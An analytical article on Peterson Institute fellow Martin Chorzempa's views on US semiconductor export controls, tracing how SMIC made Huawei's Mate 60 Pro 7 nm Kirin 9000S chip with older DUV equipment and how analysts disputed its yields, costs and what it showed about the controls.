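# Martin Chorzempa on Huawei's Mate 60 Pro and SMIC's 7-nanometre chip

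## Chorzempa and the US chip controls before the phone, 2019 to August 2023

The Chinese company Huawei launched the Mate 60 Pro smartphone on 29 August 2023. SMIC, a Chinese manufacturer, made the phone's main chip, the Kirin 9000S, at a level of technology that the United States had been trying since 2020 to stop SMIC from reaching. The United States used export controls, which are government rules that require a licence to sell certain goods, software or know-how abroad. The phone became a central case in the argument over whether such controls work.

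Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics, a think tank in Washington, had taken positions on the controls well before the launch. He joined the institute in 2017 and, according to ChinaFile, became a senior fellow in January 2021. He has been its Dennis Weatherstone Senior Fellow since 2026. According to a U.S. Chamber of Commerce biography, he studies financial technology, digital currency, export controls and the screening of foreign investment.

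### The two companies and the process node

Huawei sells telecoms networks and phones, and its subsidiary HiSilicon designs chips but does not manufacture them. HiSilicon long relied on TSMC, the Taiwanese company that leads the world in making chips to other firms' designs. According to *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel*, a study of the Mate 60 Pro by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, only Apple and Huawei were selling phones with 7-nanometre processors in late 2018, and TSMC made the chips for both. SMIC also makes chips to other firms' designs, but its technology is some years behind TSMC's. It is China's most advanced manufacturer of logic chips, which process data rather than store it.

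"7 nanometres" (7 nm) is the name of a process node, meaning a generation of chipmaking. A smaller number means that more transistors fit on a given piece of silicon and the chip generally does more work for the same power. The number once matched the size of a part of the transistor, but it no longer measures any one feature, and two manufacturers can use the same label for processes of different density. Scotten Jones (2022), in *Does SMIC have 7nm and if so, what does it mean*, compared SMIC's first 7 nm-class process with TSMC's older 10 nm one. SMIC had spaced its fins, the upright strips of silicon that carry the current, more widely than TSMC had, while the spacing of the gates and of an important wiring layer was the same. The label was therefore open to dispute, though the process was clearly well ahead of the 14 nm generation that SMIC had been selling.

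### The Entity List measures of 2019 and 2020

The first big step against Huawei was the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019). The bureau, which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, used this rule to put Huawei on the list of organisations to which nobody may sell controlled items without a licence. It cited Huawei's dealings with Iran and its efforts to obstruct the investigation into them. The listing left an obvious gap because it did not cover most chips made outside the United States, so Intel and Qualcomm kept supplying Huawei from foreign plants. HiSilicon also designed its own replacements with American software, and foreign factories equipped with American machines produced them.

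In May 2020 Commerce targeted those replacements with the foreign direct product rule, which extends US licensing to goods made abroad with American technology or equipment. The new version of the rule at first covered only HiSilicon's own designs, and Huawei stockpiled other companies' chips while it could. In August the Commerce Department (2020) widened the rule to cover any chip made with US software or technology if Huawei was a party to the deal. The wider rule hurt Huawei, whose revenue fell by 28.5 per cent between 2020 and 2021, according to CSIS. The company had sold 240 million phones in 2019, but early in 2023 it told investors that it hoped to sell 30 million that year.

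The US Bureau of Industry and Security added SMIC to the Entity List in December 2020. Its rule, *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2020), applied a presumption of denial to licences for items "uniquely required" to make chips at 10 nm and below, and case-by-case review to everything else. A Commerce official quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Adds 77 Entities to Entity List, Including China's SMIC* (2020) said SMIC "certainly would need a U.S. tool" to reach that level, and called the rule a "forward-looking technology redline".

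But very little chipmaking equipment is uniquely required for one generation. Industry sources told CSIS that manufacturers sometimes reuse more than 90 per cent of their machines when they move between the 14 nm and 10 nm generations. An exporter could therefore truthfully say that its machine also made older chips, and Commerce frequently approved the sale. Between November 2020 and April 2021 it granted 188 licences, worth nearly $42 billion, for supplies to SMIC, according to a Reuters count that CSIS cites. Refusals became the norm for SMIC's most advanced plants only after August 2021. The listing definitely stopped little besides extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, the newest way of printing circuits, and the only company selling complete EUV machines was Dutch.

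SMIC could make 7 nm-class chips without it. In the summer of 2022 the Canadian firm TechInsights, which takes chips apart to see how they were built, examined a processor for mining Bitcoin. The firm reported in *SMIC 7nm technology found in MinerVa Bitcoin Miner* that SMIC appeared to have used 7 nm technology, and that this "may be leading to a true 7nm process". The caution was reasonable, because a mining chip has little of the dense memory that a phone processor needs and is therefore easier to manufacture. Writing for TechInsights in *SMIC’s Next Generation Process*, Jason Abt explained that older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines can print 7 nm features, with added complexity, and said he expected SMIC's capacity to be very limited. Still, anyone following the industry knew more than a year before the Mate 60 Pro that SMIC had passed the threshold that Commerce set in 2020.

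### The October 2022 controls and the wait for allies

On 7 October 2022 the Biden administration replaced this company-by-company approach with rules for all of China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) describes two sets of restrictions. One limited sales of powerful chips for artificial intelligence and supercomputers. The other, which affected SMIC, limited access to the tools and expertise for making advanced chips in China.

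The threshold for logic chips was "16nm or 14nm, or below", provided that the transistors were non-planar. In a non-planar transistor, the current runs through a raised fin instead of flat along the surface of the silicon, as it does in older, planar ones. The fin gives better control over very small switches. The rule has two numbers because the big contract manufacturers switched to non-planar transistors at roughly the same point, but some called that generation 16 nm and others 14 nm. The bureau set separate thresholds for memory chips.

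If a Chinese-owned plant made chips at or beyond the threshold, a US supplier needed a licence to send it equipment or spare parts, and could expect a refusal. Americans also needed a licence to help such a plant through their own work or advice. SMIC had been selling 14 nm chips since 2019, so the rules covered production lines that were already running, and they clearly covered a 7 nm line. The rules were weaker for much ordinary equipment, because the restriction depended on what the seller knew about its use. A buyer might say that a machine was for 28 nm chips and then use it to make more advanced ones.

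The larger gap was abroad, because the United States acted before the Netherlands and Japan, the other main sources of advanced chipmaking machines. According to CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*, it did so because Chinese firms were already buying equipment as fast as they could, and because Washington wanted to show its allies that it would bear costs itself before asking them to. Japan's restrictions took effect in late July 2023. They cover 23 types of technology and, according to CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger*, do not single out China. The Dutch minister announced her country's measures on 8 March 2023 and published them on 30 June, and they came into force on 1 September, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *Government publishes additional export measures for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2023). That was three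 days after Huawei launched the phone, and Dutch companies could still complete deliveries under existing licences until 1 January 2024.

Chinese buyers thus had more than nine months in which they could still buy most non-American machines, and for much of that time they knew that restrictions were coming. According to a *Financial Times* analysis of customs data reported by CSIS, Chinese imports of chipmaking equipment rose from $2.9 billion in June and July 2022 to $5.0 billion in the same two months of 2023, with most of it coming from the Netherlands and Japan. The American rules had therefore not yet cut China off from foreign equipment, though these totals cover every chipmaker in the country and do not show how much equipment reached SMIC's 7 nm lines.

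### What Chorzempa argued

Chorzempa first assessed the October rules within weeks of their release, in ChinaTalk's *US-China Chip War with the Chip Avengers*, a roundtable with three other analysts. He mainly argued that earlier controls had tried to freeze or slow China's progress, whereas these were "an attempt to roll back and degrade China's existing capabilities". As evidence, he cited the thresholds, which the administration had set at levels China had already reached. China could make logic chips at 14 to 16 nm, and YMTC, its leading maker of flash memory, had reached the memory threshold. CSIS's *Assessing the New Semiconductor Export Controls* interprets the policy in the same way.

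He also took the thresholds as a sign that the administration "was in a bit of a rush". This is the weaker inference, because a government that wants to push a rival backwards will set its limits at or behind the rival's present position whether or not it is in a hurry. His account of where China stood was also a little out of date, given what TechInsights had found that summer. If anything, that correction strengthens his description of the policy, because the threshold lay further behind SMIC's best work than he suggested, and the controls therefore had more to undo.

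Chorzempa thought the rules were in one respect narrower than they looked, because the foreign direct product rule, which he called "the really big gun", applied to AI chips and supercomputers but not to ordinary logic or memory. As he understood it, Chinese firms could still have 14 nm chips made at TSMC. He also expected companies to adapt. A supplier with a lot of business in China might remove as much American technology as possible from its products so that US law would no longer apply to them. Doug O'Laughlin and Jay Goldberg also spoke that day about what China itself would have to master to get around the controls, and the doubts about Chinese manufacturing were theirs, not Chorzempa's.

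He made the argument about adaptation at greater length in *New US Export Controls*, a March 2023 paper written with Laura von Daniels, who heads research on the Americas at SWP, the German foreign-policy institute that published it. They argue that unilateral controls will not keep dual-use technology (goods with both civilian and military uses) from China, because a buyer can turn to a seller in another country, which can then use the revenue to outcompete American firms. As a warning, they cite satellites, on which the United States imposed stricter controls in 1999 than the rest of the world did. Within a decade, the US share of the satellite market fell from 73 to 25 per cent.

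Their other main example is Huawei. They say the 2019 listing had gaps and gave even American companies a reason to move production abroad so that they could keep selling. They say it also pushed China towards self-reliance, the goal of making advanced chips, and the tools for them, without foreign suppliers. They grant that the August 2020 rule was "a serious blow", but note that Huawei survived it. They write that technology is "hard – if not impossible – to control forever", and over the longer run they worry about the "designing out" of American parts, since each such decision leaves Washington with less leverage for the next round of controls.

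There is decent evidence that the incentive for self-reliance Chorzempa and von Daniels describe was real, but in 2023 China was still a long way from having an independent supply of tools. YMTC had more than 800 people working full time for two years on removing American suppliers, according to a 2021 *Nikkei Asia* report that CSIS cites. CSIS also cites an estimate by Doug Fuller of the Copenhagen Business School that Chinese toolmakers raised their share of the home market from 8.5 per cent in 2020 to 25 per cent in the first ten months of 2022. But those sales were overwhelmingly for older generations of chip. Industry experts told CSIS that Chinese firms together could not supply even a tenth of the types of advanced equipment that a 7 nm plant needs.

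In July 2023 Chorzempa wrote about South Korea, whose chipmakers had about 40 per cent of their production in China, in a 14-page brief for the Peterson Institute. Asia Business Daily's *'US-China Tech Competition Battlefield'* reports its main findings. He wrote that the controls had partly benefited Korean firms by keeping advanced equipment from their Chinese competitors, so he evidently thought that the tool restrictions had some effect. Most of the reported argument is about Micron, an American memory maker whose products China had banned. Politicians in Washington wanted Samsung and SK Hynix to promise not to take over Micron's sales. Chorzempa doubted that such a promise could work, because memory chips pass through distributors and demand swings with the market, so nobody could say for certain which new orders had once been Micron's. If the firms agreed among themselves to hold their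 market shares, they would also risk antitrust suits. The SWP paper describes a similar problem, in which allied companies stand to gain from whatever the Americans no longer sell.

### What his reasoning implied for SMIC

Chorzempa did not forecast what SMIC would make, or when, in either the roundtable or the SWP paper, so any expectation about the phone has to be inferred from his general argument. The safest inference is that SMIC would keep advancing for as long as Dutch and Japanese suppliers could sell to it, since he and von Daniels had said plainly that controls leak without a coalition. A reader might also have expected Huawei to move its orders to a Chinese manufacturer after losing TSMC. His argument gives no basis for inferring whether SMIC could fill those orders cheaply or in large numbers.

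If the October 2022 controls were meant to push China back behind 14 nm, as Chorzempa believed, a new 7 nm phone chip from SMIC would count as a failure by the administration's own standard. He described that aim but did not say the controls would achieve it.

His reasoning helps least with timing. Designing out American parts takes years, and on that logic alone few people would have predicted a 7 nm phone less than eleven months after the October 2022 rules. The Bitcoin chip was the better guide. According to CSIS, SMIC had been working on N+2, the version of its 7 nm-class process used for the Mate 60 Pro, since at least early 2020. That was before SMIC was added to the Entity List and more than two years before the October 2022 rules.

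## How SMIC made the chip with older equipment, and at what cost

Huawei began taking online orders for the Mate 60 Pro on Tuesday 29 August 2023, while the US Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo, was visiting China. It reached Huawei's shops the following Sunday. The 512-gigabyte version cost 6,999 yuan, or about $960, according to The China Project's *Huawei’s latest smartphone defies U.S. export restrictions* (2023). By that weekend TechInsights, which had examined SMIC's Bitcoin chip a year earlier, had taken one of the phones apart for Bloomberg.

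TechInsights measured the Kirin 9000S at 107 square millimetres and identified SMIC as the manufacturer from features on the silicon. The chip's circuits were finer than those of SMIC's 14 nm process and coarser than those of 5 nm chips. The spacing of the gates, fins and lower layers of wiring led the analysts to conclude that SMIC had used N+2. The Kirin 9000S was much more advanced than the Bitcoin chip, but it was a step back for Huawei. TechInsights' *China's SMIC Plays 7 nm Card* points out that its predecessor, the Kirin 9000, was a 5 nm chip made by TSMC.

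### How older machines reach 7 nm

To make one layer of a chip, a manufacturer coats a wafer (a silicon disc, here 300 mm across) with a light-sensitive film. A machine called a scanner then shines light through a mask, a template of the circuit, to print the pattern onto the film. The manufacturer then etches the pattern into the material underneath.

The wavelength of the light limits how fine the pattern can be. DUV scanners like SMIC's use 193 nm light, and a single exposure can't print lines less than 80 nm apart, measured from a point on one line to the same point on the next, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *New Patterning Options Emerging*. The tightest wiring in a 7 nm chip has to be about 40 nm apart by the same measure. EUV scanners use 13.5 nm light and can print such lines more directly.

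Multi-patterning gets round the limit by making one fine layer in several coarser steps. In the simplest version, designers split the pattern between two masks, so that the lines on each are far enough apart to print. The factory prints and etches the first set of lines, coats the wafer again, then prints and etches the second set in the gaps.

Another version needs only one exposure to make the lines. The factory prints widely spaced lines, deposits a thin film on both sides of each, and removes the originals. This leaves two narrow lines in place of each original, and repeating the process gives four. But the lines run unbroken across the chip, so the factory needs more masks and exposures to cut them into useful shapes.

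Semiconductor Engineering counts 40 to 50 mask layers for a 28 nm chip and 60 at 14 or 10 nm, and reported that the industry expected 80 to 85 at 7 nm. Patel, Ahmad and Xie (2023), of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, estimated a lower number for SMIC in *China AI & Semiconductors Rise*, a little over 60, of which about 40 were critical. They assumed that a scanner could expose 165 wafers an hour, half the rate its maker advertised. At that rate, a wafer that needs 60 exposures occupies a scanner for about 22 minutes. The 15 scanners they expected in SMIC's first 7 nm plant by mid-2024 could handle about 30,000 wafers a month if they never stopped, or about 22,000 if each wafer needed 80 exposures.

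Each pass also adds a chance of spoiling the chip. The factory has to align every new pattern with the existing ones to within a few nanometres, and a misplaced line or cut can cause a short circuit. Regina Freed of the toolmaker Applied Materials told Semiconductor Engineering that placing features relative to each other was "our fundamental roadblock". Small losses compound across layers, so if every layer left 99 per cent of chips intact (a made-up figure), 60 layers would leave 55 per cent working and 80 layers would leave 45 per cent.

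Fred Chen, a lithography specialist writing for SemiWiki, calculates that printing and etching a layer twice with DUV costs much less than one EUV exposure and uses half the energy. For a future 5 nm process, where the lack of EUV is a greater handicap, Patel and his co-authors estimated that doing without it would raise the total cost of processing a wafer by only about 20 per cent, not counting any loss of yield. So the economics of the Kirin 9000S depend mostly on how many chips on each wafer worked.

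TSMC had already shown that the method could be commercially viable. Its first 7 nm process, which entered volume production in 2018, used DUV with triple and quadruple patterning, according to AnandTech's *TSMC Kicks Off Volume Production of 7nm Chips*. By early 2019 that process accounted for 22 per cent of TSMC's revenue, and the company introduced EUV only in a later version. Intel had much more trouble with multi-patterning on its comparable process, which it called 10 nm, and lost years as a result. SMIC used multi-patterning with less help from its suppliers than either company had.

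### Where the machines came from

Chinese companies designed and made the chip, but much of the equipment used to make it was foreign. Koc and Hawkins (2024), in *U.S. chipmaking gear helped make the advanced processor*, reported for Bloomberg that SMIC had used machines from two Californian companies, Applied Materials and Lam Research, and from the Dutch firm ASML. Some of their sources, all anonymous, said SMIC had obtained the American machines before the October 2022 controls. Chinese toolmakers could not yet replace all the foreign equipment, and the country's leading scanner maker was several generations behind ASML.

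The controls made these machines harder to maintain because American companies had to withdraw their engineers. Dutch and Japanese engineers could still service many of the other machines.

SemiAnalysis went further and alleged that SMIC had kept getting new equipment. According to Patel and colleagues, SMIC was buying tools for "28nm" lines and moving them to 7 nm production. They added that China could still import ASML's NXT:1980 series of DUV scanners, the model TSMC had used to produce more than 100,000 7 nm wafers a month. Both accounts could be true, since SMIC could have made its first 7 nm chips on machines it already owned and expanded with ones it bought later. But Bloomberg's report supports only the claim about machines SMIC already owned, and SemiAnalysis gave no documents for the alleged diversion.

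### How many of the chips worked

SMIC published no yield for N+2 and, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's New Mystery 7nm Chip from Chinese Fab Defies US Sanctions*, had never confirmed that it made chips at this level. All yield figures are therefore outsiders' estimates, and those from 2023 differ greatly.

The lowest yield estimate came from Douglas Fuller of the Copenhagen Business School, who told The China Project that "industry rumors" put the figure below 10 per cent, "which is terrible". He gave no other basis for it. CSIS's *Contextualizing the National Security Concerns over China’s Domestically Produced High-End Chip* gives 15 per cent as a possible low. Before the launch, Donnie Teng of Nomura Securities had suggested about 50 per cent, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's Breakthrough 7nm Chips Projected at 50% Yield*.

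Patel and his co-authors called the 10 per cent figure "nonsense" and judged the yield to be good. They had heard from sources in China that SMIC's process left about 0.14 defects per square centimetre, roughly twice as many as TSMC's best processes. They also argued that the lines in TechInsights' images looked straight, whereas a poor process tends to produce wavy ones, and that test results varied little from phone to phone. They reasoned that a manufacturer with a weak process usually loosens its standards to sell more of its output, which makes performance vary between phones.

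Patel rightly conceded in Zhang and Schneider (2023), *Huawei, SMIC, and Future of Export Controls*, that this evidence was "soft". TechInsights photographed a chip that had passed SMIC's tests, so its pictures show little about the chips that failed. The phones' even performance is weak evidence for the same reason, since a manufacturer that cared more about the launch than about cost could have discarded every mediocre chip and still shipped very uniform phones. The defect figure is hearsay, though more specific than Fuller's rumour.

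In February 2024, an Asia Times article gave two incompatible estimates of SMIC's 7 nm yield. Chip engineers thought SMIC might manage 50 per cent, while experts cited by the *Financial Times* put its yield at less than a third of TSMC's, which would mean at most 33 per cent even if every TSMC chip worked. According to the same *Financial Times* report, SMIC charged 40 to 50 per cent more than TSMC for comparable chips. That November, a Bloomberg source spoke of "poor yield and reliability issues" on the 7 nm lines, according to Fortune (2024).

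SemiAnalysis itself had become more pessimistic by September 2025, when Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* that yields on SMIC's 7 nm-class processes were poor. They attributed this partly to the immaturity of the process and partly to the very large AI chips Huawei was by then ordering. They still thought phone chips made better business sense for SMIC, so they kept at least part of their earlier view of the Kirin 9000S.

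### What SMIC's accounts reveal

Some analysts looked for the cost of the phone chip in SMIC's results. SMIC (2024) reported a gross margin of 13.7 per cent for the first quarter of 2024, down from 20.8 per cent a year earlier. Revenue rose by 20 per cent, but the cost of sales rose by 31 per cent. Richard Windsor of the research firm Radio Free Mobile wrote on his blog that multi-patterning was part of the reason, and Earl Lum of EJL Wireless Research saw a possible "yield hit", according to Light Reading's *Huawei's 5G phones and the cost to China's biggest chipmaker* (2024). SMIC mostly blamed depreciation, the accounting charge for the new equipment it was bringing into use.

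The accounts support Windsor and Lum less than the headline numbers suggest. SMIC shipped 43 per cent more wafers than a year earlier, so both depreciation and other costs per wafer fell. The margin shrank because revenue per wafer fell faster, by about 16 per cent. A price war in older chips is the more likely cause. Caixin Global (2024) reported that smaller Chinese manufacturers had been cutting prices to win customers, and that the profit of Hua Hong, a rival that makes only older chips, fell by 79 per cent in the same quarter.

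The low margin did not last either. SMIC (2025) reported a gross margin of 22.5 per cent ($506 million on revenue of $2,247 million) for the first quarter of 2025, when it was still producing 7 nm chips for Huawei. These figures cover the whole company, so they could easily include heavy losses on one process. If Huawei paid by the wafer, as chip designers commonly do, a low yield would have raised Huawei's costs but hardly affected SMIC's.

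### What a low yield would have cost

A simple calculation shows how much the disagreement matters. The cost of each working chip is the cost of a wafer divided by the number of working chips on it:

cost per good chip = wafer cost ÷ (chips per wafer × yield)

About 600 chips the size of the Kirin 9000S fit on a wafer. The figures below are illustrative. They assume that processing one wafer costs $10,000, and they exclude the costs of design, testing and packaging.

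| Yield | Good chips per wafer | Cost per good chip | Wafers for 15 million phones | Cost of those wafers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 480 | $21 | 31,000 | $0.3 billion |
| 30% | 180 | $56 | 83,000 | $0.8 billion |
| 10% | 60 | $167 | 250,000 | $2.5 billion |

Even at Fuller's 10 per cent yield, the chip would cost about a sixth of the phone's $960 price. That would be a lot for one component, but a company determined to return to the market could bear it. A more expensive wafer would raise every cost in the table in proportion.

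The number of wafers needed is the more serious problem. Just after the launch, Huawei's suppliers told Chinese media about a production target whose lower end was 15 million phones. At the 30,000 wafers a month that SemiAnalysis thought SMIC could reach, making enough chips for that many phones would take about a month with a yield of 80 per cent, but more than eight months with a yield of 10 per cent, which would leave no capacity for anything else during that time.

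Early sales were too small to show which yield estimate was closer to the truth. Chinese media reported 800,000 sales by 1 September, and Huawei sold 1.6 million of the phones in the first six weeks, according to Lim (2024), in *Huawei reportedly keeps getting advanced chips*. For 1.6 million phones, SMIC would have needed about 3,300 wafers at an 80 per cent yield and about 27,000 at 10 per cent. It could have made even the larger number in the months before the launch.

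### Why a large chip suffers more

A phone chip is a forgiving product because it is small. If defects fall on a wafer at random, the chance that a chip escapes them all is

yield = exp(−A × D)

where A is the chip's area in square centimetres and D is the average number of defects per square centimetre. Doubling the area squares the yield, so a yield of 50 per cent becomes 25.

Huawei's Ascend 910B, an AI chip, has an area of about 665 square millimetres, more than six times that of the Kirin 9000S. With the 0.14 defects per square centimetre that SemiAnalysis had heard about, the formula gives a yield of 86 per cent for the phone chip and 39 per cent for the AI chip. Only about 80 of the AI chips fit on a wafer, so a $10,000 wafer would produce about 31 good ones, costing about $320 each, compared with about 516 good phone chips costing $19 each.

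The lowest estimate, of a 10 per cent yield on the phone chip, implies more than two defects per square centimetre under the same formula. At that density, fewer than one 910B in a million would be free of defects. But SMIC did later make such chips, and a source told CSIS that about 20 per cent of them were fully functional, according to an extract on SemiWiki from a 2025 report by Gregory Allen. By the formula, that figure implies a yield of roughly 77 per cent for a chip the size of the Kirin 9000S.

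This is a rough guide at best. SMIC had had well over a year to improve by then, real defects tend to cluster, and some chips fail because they are too slow rather than broken. Still, if Allen's source was even approximately right, the yield could have been below 10 per cent only in the first months.

TrendForce (2025) relayed a *Financial Times* report that the yield of Huawei's next AI chip, the 910C, had reached nearly 40 per cent. This higher figure is less useful for judging SMIC's production because, according to the research group Epoch AI, a teardown of a 910C found that TSMC had made the processors inside.

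Manufacturers can also sell some of the chips that the formula counts as lost. An AI chip contains many copies of the same computing unit, so the maker can switch off a faulty one and sell the chip as a slower model. Allen's source said that an unknown share of the 910Bs worked in this reduced form, but few of Huawei's customers wanted them.

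## What the phone showed about export controls: Chorzempa and other analysts

Chorzempa has made no known comment on the Mate 60 Pro, including on SMIC's yield, its costs, the limits of its older equipment or the state's role in the project. He may well have discussed the phone in an interview or at an event, since it fell within his field. The best basis for inferring his view is his brief on South Korea, published in July 2023, a few weeks before the launch.

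### What Chorzempa expected of the equipment controls

In *How US chip controls on China benefit and cost Korean firms*, Chorzempa (2023) called the restrictions on chipmaking equipment the most "important and impactful" of the October 2022 controls. He expected Chinese chipmaking to "fall further behind the cutting edge" unless Washington changed its thresholds or China learned to make advanced tools itself, and he thought Chinese tools would lag for the foreseeable future. He wrote that few of the best machines are interchangeable and that even a running plant needs its suppliers' expertise, software and parts.

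Chorzempa's evidence that the controls were having an effect came from memory chips. YMTC had nearly reached a deal to supply Apple, and industry forecasts for its output in 2023 went from 60 per cent growth before the controls to a 7 per cent fall after them. But YMTC is a poor guide to SMIC. As Chorzempa points out, about 90 per cent of the demand for memory is for the newest generation, so a memory maker that can't upgrade quickly loses its market, while a maker of logic chips can keep earning money from old ones. SMIC also had a customer, Huawei, that could not take its best designs to TSMC.

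The phone probably would not have led Chorzempa to withdraw his forecast, though this is an inference. By his dating, TSMC was making 16 nm chips around 2013, six years before SMIC sold its comparable 14 nm ones. TSMC's 7 nm process entered volume production in 2018, five years before the Mate 60 Pro. On that rough measure, SMIC had not fallen further behind by August 2023. But his forecast was about what would happen once China could no longer buy foreign tools, and the phone came too early to test that because it launched before the new Dutch restrictions took effect.

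The phone casts more doubt on his point about servicing. An analyst quoted by The Wire China said that SMIC had all its equipment running before October 2022, and that the controls were designed to hurt it by cutting off spare parts and maintenance. SMIC kept the plant running and improved its technology, which the analyst said "really challenged the assumption underlying the policy". But this only partly tested the assumption, because many Dutch and Japanese engineers could still come after the American ones had left, and SMIC may have had parts in stock. Chorzempa and von Daniels had warned in March that controls would leak in much this way if allies did not take part.

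### The dispute in late 2023

SemiAnalysis made the bluntest case against the controls. *Have US sanctions failed to hurt China’s chip production?* (Tsui, 2023) quotes the firm as saying it was "abundantly clear" that they were failing and would not keep China from breaking through the barriers of the previous autumn. The firm said SMIC already had a true 7 nm process with good yields, and the rules were too loose to stop it from expanding. The United States was still granting licences to toolmakers, some of which were possibly "turning a blind eye". Patel told Zhang and Schneider that the licences were "practically irrelevant" because a blacklisted company could buy through any number of shell companies.

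The US measures had removed about 190 million Huawei phone processors a year from the market, which mainly benefited Qualcomm and the Taiwanese chip designer MediaTek. SemiAnalysis also estimated that the two companies could together lose as much as $7.6 billion in revenue if Huawei recovered fully.

The argument about enforcement is the stronger part of this case, since it would hold even if SMIC's yield were poor. The revenue figure assumes that Huawei would sell phones on its old scale of 190 million, more than twelve times the 15 million at the lower end of the target that suppliers were discussing after the launch.

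Other analysts doubted that SMIC could go much further. Digits to Dollars, a consultancy that Tsui also quotes, thought Chinese companies had reached their technical limit, and warned that benchmark tests are a limited guide to how a phone performs in use. Antonia Hmaidi of the Mercator Institute for China Studies in Berlin told The Japan Times (2023) that the chip was more of a political success, because SMIC would struggle to scale up production with DUV machines. But Burn Lin, a former vice-president of TSMC, expected SMIC to reach 5 nm with the machines it had, according to a Bloomberg report in the South China Morning Post, and thought the United States would do better to protect its lead in chip design.

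The officials in charge of the controls said the controls were working, although not always with much confidence. In September 2023 Raimondo said there was "no evidence" that China could make such chips at scale, according to CSIS. Lim (2023), in *Why U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo is calling Huawei's new phone*, reported that at a Senate hearing on 4 October she called the reports of the chip "incredibly disturbing" and said she needed "different tools" for enforcement. The statements are compatible, because the first was about volume and the second was about SMIC's ability to make the chip at all. But the lack of evidence showed little, because the phone had only just launched and SMIC published nothing about the process.

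Thea Kendler, the assistant secretary for export administration, told a House panel that "neither the performance nor yields may match the market of the device", according to Tom's Hardware's *US officials doubt China's SMIC foundry can produce enough 7nm chips*. She also said that the chip performed worse than what Huawei had years earlier, and took this as a sign that the controls were slowing China.

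Kendler's comparison is fair for Huawei, which had gone from a 5 nm chip back to a 7 nm one. But Huawei lost the 5 nm chip because the May 2020 rule stopped TSMC from making HiSilicon's designs. The comparison doesn't show whether the October 2022 controls had slowed SMIC, whose own earlier chips were less advanced than the Kirin 9000S.

Gregory Allen, who wrote CSIS's study of the phone, accepted that the controls had fallen short of their aims but denied that this made them useless. The controls had kept Huawei out of the 5G phone market for years by restricting its access to chips, design software and chipmaking equipment. The Mate 60 Pro brought Huawei back into that market, but the company could not recover the sales it had lost. On this view, the controls should be judged against what would have happened without them.

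Allen's position is the closest to what Chorzempa had written before the launch. Like Allen, Chorzempa and von Daniels had accepted that the August 2020 rule hurt Huawei but doubted that controls could last. Chorzempa put more weight than Allen on companies designing American parts out of their products. He would have agreed less with SemiAnalysis, at least on equipment, because his July brief describes restrictions that were already hurting a leading Chinese chipmaker, though he shared its view that a determined buyer finds another seller.

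Megan Hogan, a colleague of Chorzempa's and then a junior fellow at the Peterson Institute, did write about the phone. In *Export Controls Are Only a Short-Term Solution to China’s Chip Progress* (2023), she called it "a win for the United States, not China". Nothing suggests that she was writing for Chorzempa.

Hogan argued that SMIC could already make 7 nm chips before October 2022, so nobody should have expected the controls to take that ability away. She thought they should be judged by how far they impeded SMIC's further progress. She noted that the phone had sold out almost at once, which suggested a small stock, and that even the more generous yield estimates were far below an industry norm of 90 per cent. She would have been more alarmed if a Chinese firm had moved on to 5 nm, and she thought 3 nm was almost certainly out of reach without EUV.

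Hogan's test is sensible, but her evidence doesn't settle it, because a phone can sell out when supply is small or when demand is large. She also counted "minimal improvement" in SMIC's yield as a success for the controls, although nobody outside the company knew what the yield had been before them. She took seriously a suggestion by analysts at the investment bank Jefferies that some of the phones might contain old TSMC processors. She supported it by noting that users had found stored SK Hynix memory in their phones, but memory is a different component, and its origin is weak evidence of who made the processor.

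### What the controls were for

These analysts were often judging the controls against different aims, and Chorzempa's own description of the aim changed. In October 2022 he saw the controls as an attempt to push China back from what it could already do. By July 2023 he was writing that the thresholds lay about where SMIC and YMTC "were about to produce at scale", which sounds more like an attempt to freeze China's progress.

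By either standard, the phone counts against the controls. *Huawei's new Mate 60 phones are a lesson in unintended consequences*, from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank in Canberra, counts the 14 nm limit among the controls' more overt failures. Hogan agreed that the controls were meant to freeze China at 14 nm and called this unrealistic. Hogan's point is a good reason to stop expecting a freeze, but it is also a criticism of the people who chose the limit.

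The administration had also described a looser aim. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, said in a speech cited in Chorzempa's brief that the United States should keep "as large a lead as possible" in technologies such as chips. The controls look better by that standard. Apple began selling phones with 3 nm chips from TSMC within a month of Huawei's launch, so China's best phone chip was still two full generations behind. If the aim was to raise China's costs, the controls had some effect, because multi-patterning added steps to SMIC's manufacturing. How much this raised costs depends on SMIC's yield, which is disputed.

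The United States officially justified the export controls on military grounds, and the phone is weak evidence either way on that point. Chorzempa noted that the finished chips the United States had stopped selling to China were for AI and supercomputers, not ordinary consumer devices. But a 7 nm plant can also make processors for other uses, so a good phone chip made it more plausible that China could replace some of the banned ones.

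### What China would have built without them

An analyst who says the controls slowed China needs some idea of what would have happened without them, and the answer differs for Huawei and SMIC. Without the 2020 rules, HiSilicon would very probably have stayed with TSMC, and Huawei's 2023 phone would have had a better chip than the Kirin 9000S. The phone therefore shows that the rules set Huawei back.

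The effect on SMIC is less clear. The controls kept it from buying EUV machines, which would have made 7 nm production simpler and 5 nm much easier. But they also led Huawei, China's best chip designer, to become its customer. If Huawei had been free to use TSMC, SMIC might have had its 7 nm process but no orders for phone chips. The first advanced Chinese-made 5G phone processor was therefore partly a product of the controls, which fits Chorzempa and von Daniels's warning about self-reliance.

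Removing only the October 2022 rules would have changed less. SMIC had been developing N+2 since at least early 2020 and owned much of the equipment, so the phone would probably have appeared at about the same time. With American engineers still in the plant and American tools still on sale, SMIC could have made more chips, more cheaply. If the October rules worked, the effect would show in the volume and cost of production over the following years rather than in the phone's launch date.

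### State money and self-reliance

China could have escaped the controls without becoming self-reliant if SMIC had made the chip with foreign tools at the state's expense. China set up its main chip investment fund, known as the Big Fund, in 2014 and raised $21 billion for the first phase, with money from the finance ministry and the China Development Bank. According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *China's Defiant Chip Strategy* (2024), the fund distributed this money among at least 3,000 entities, including SMIC, the chipmaker Hua Hong and Huawei.

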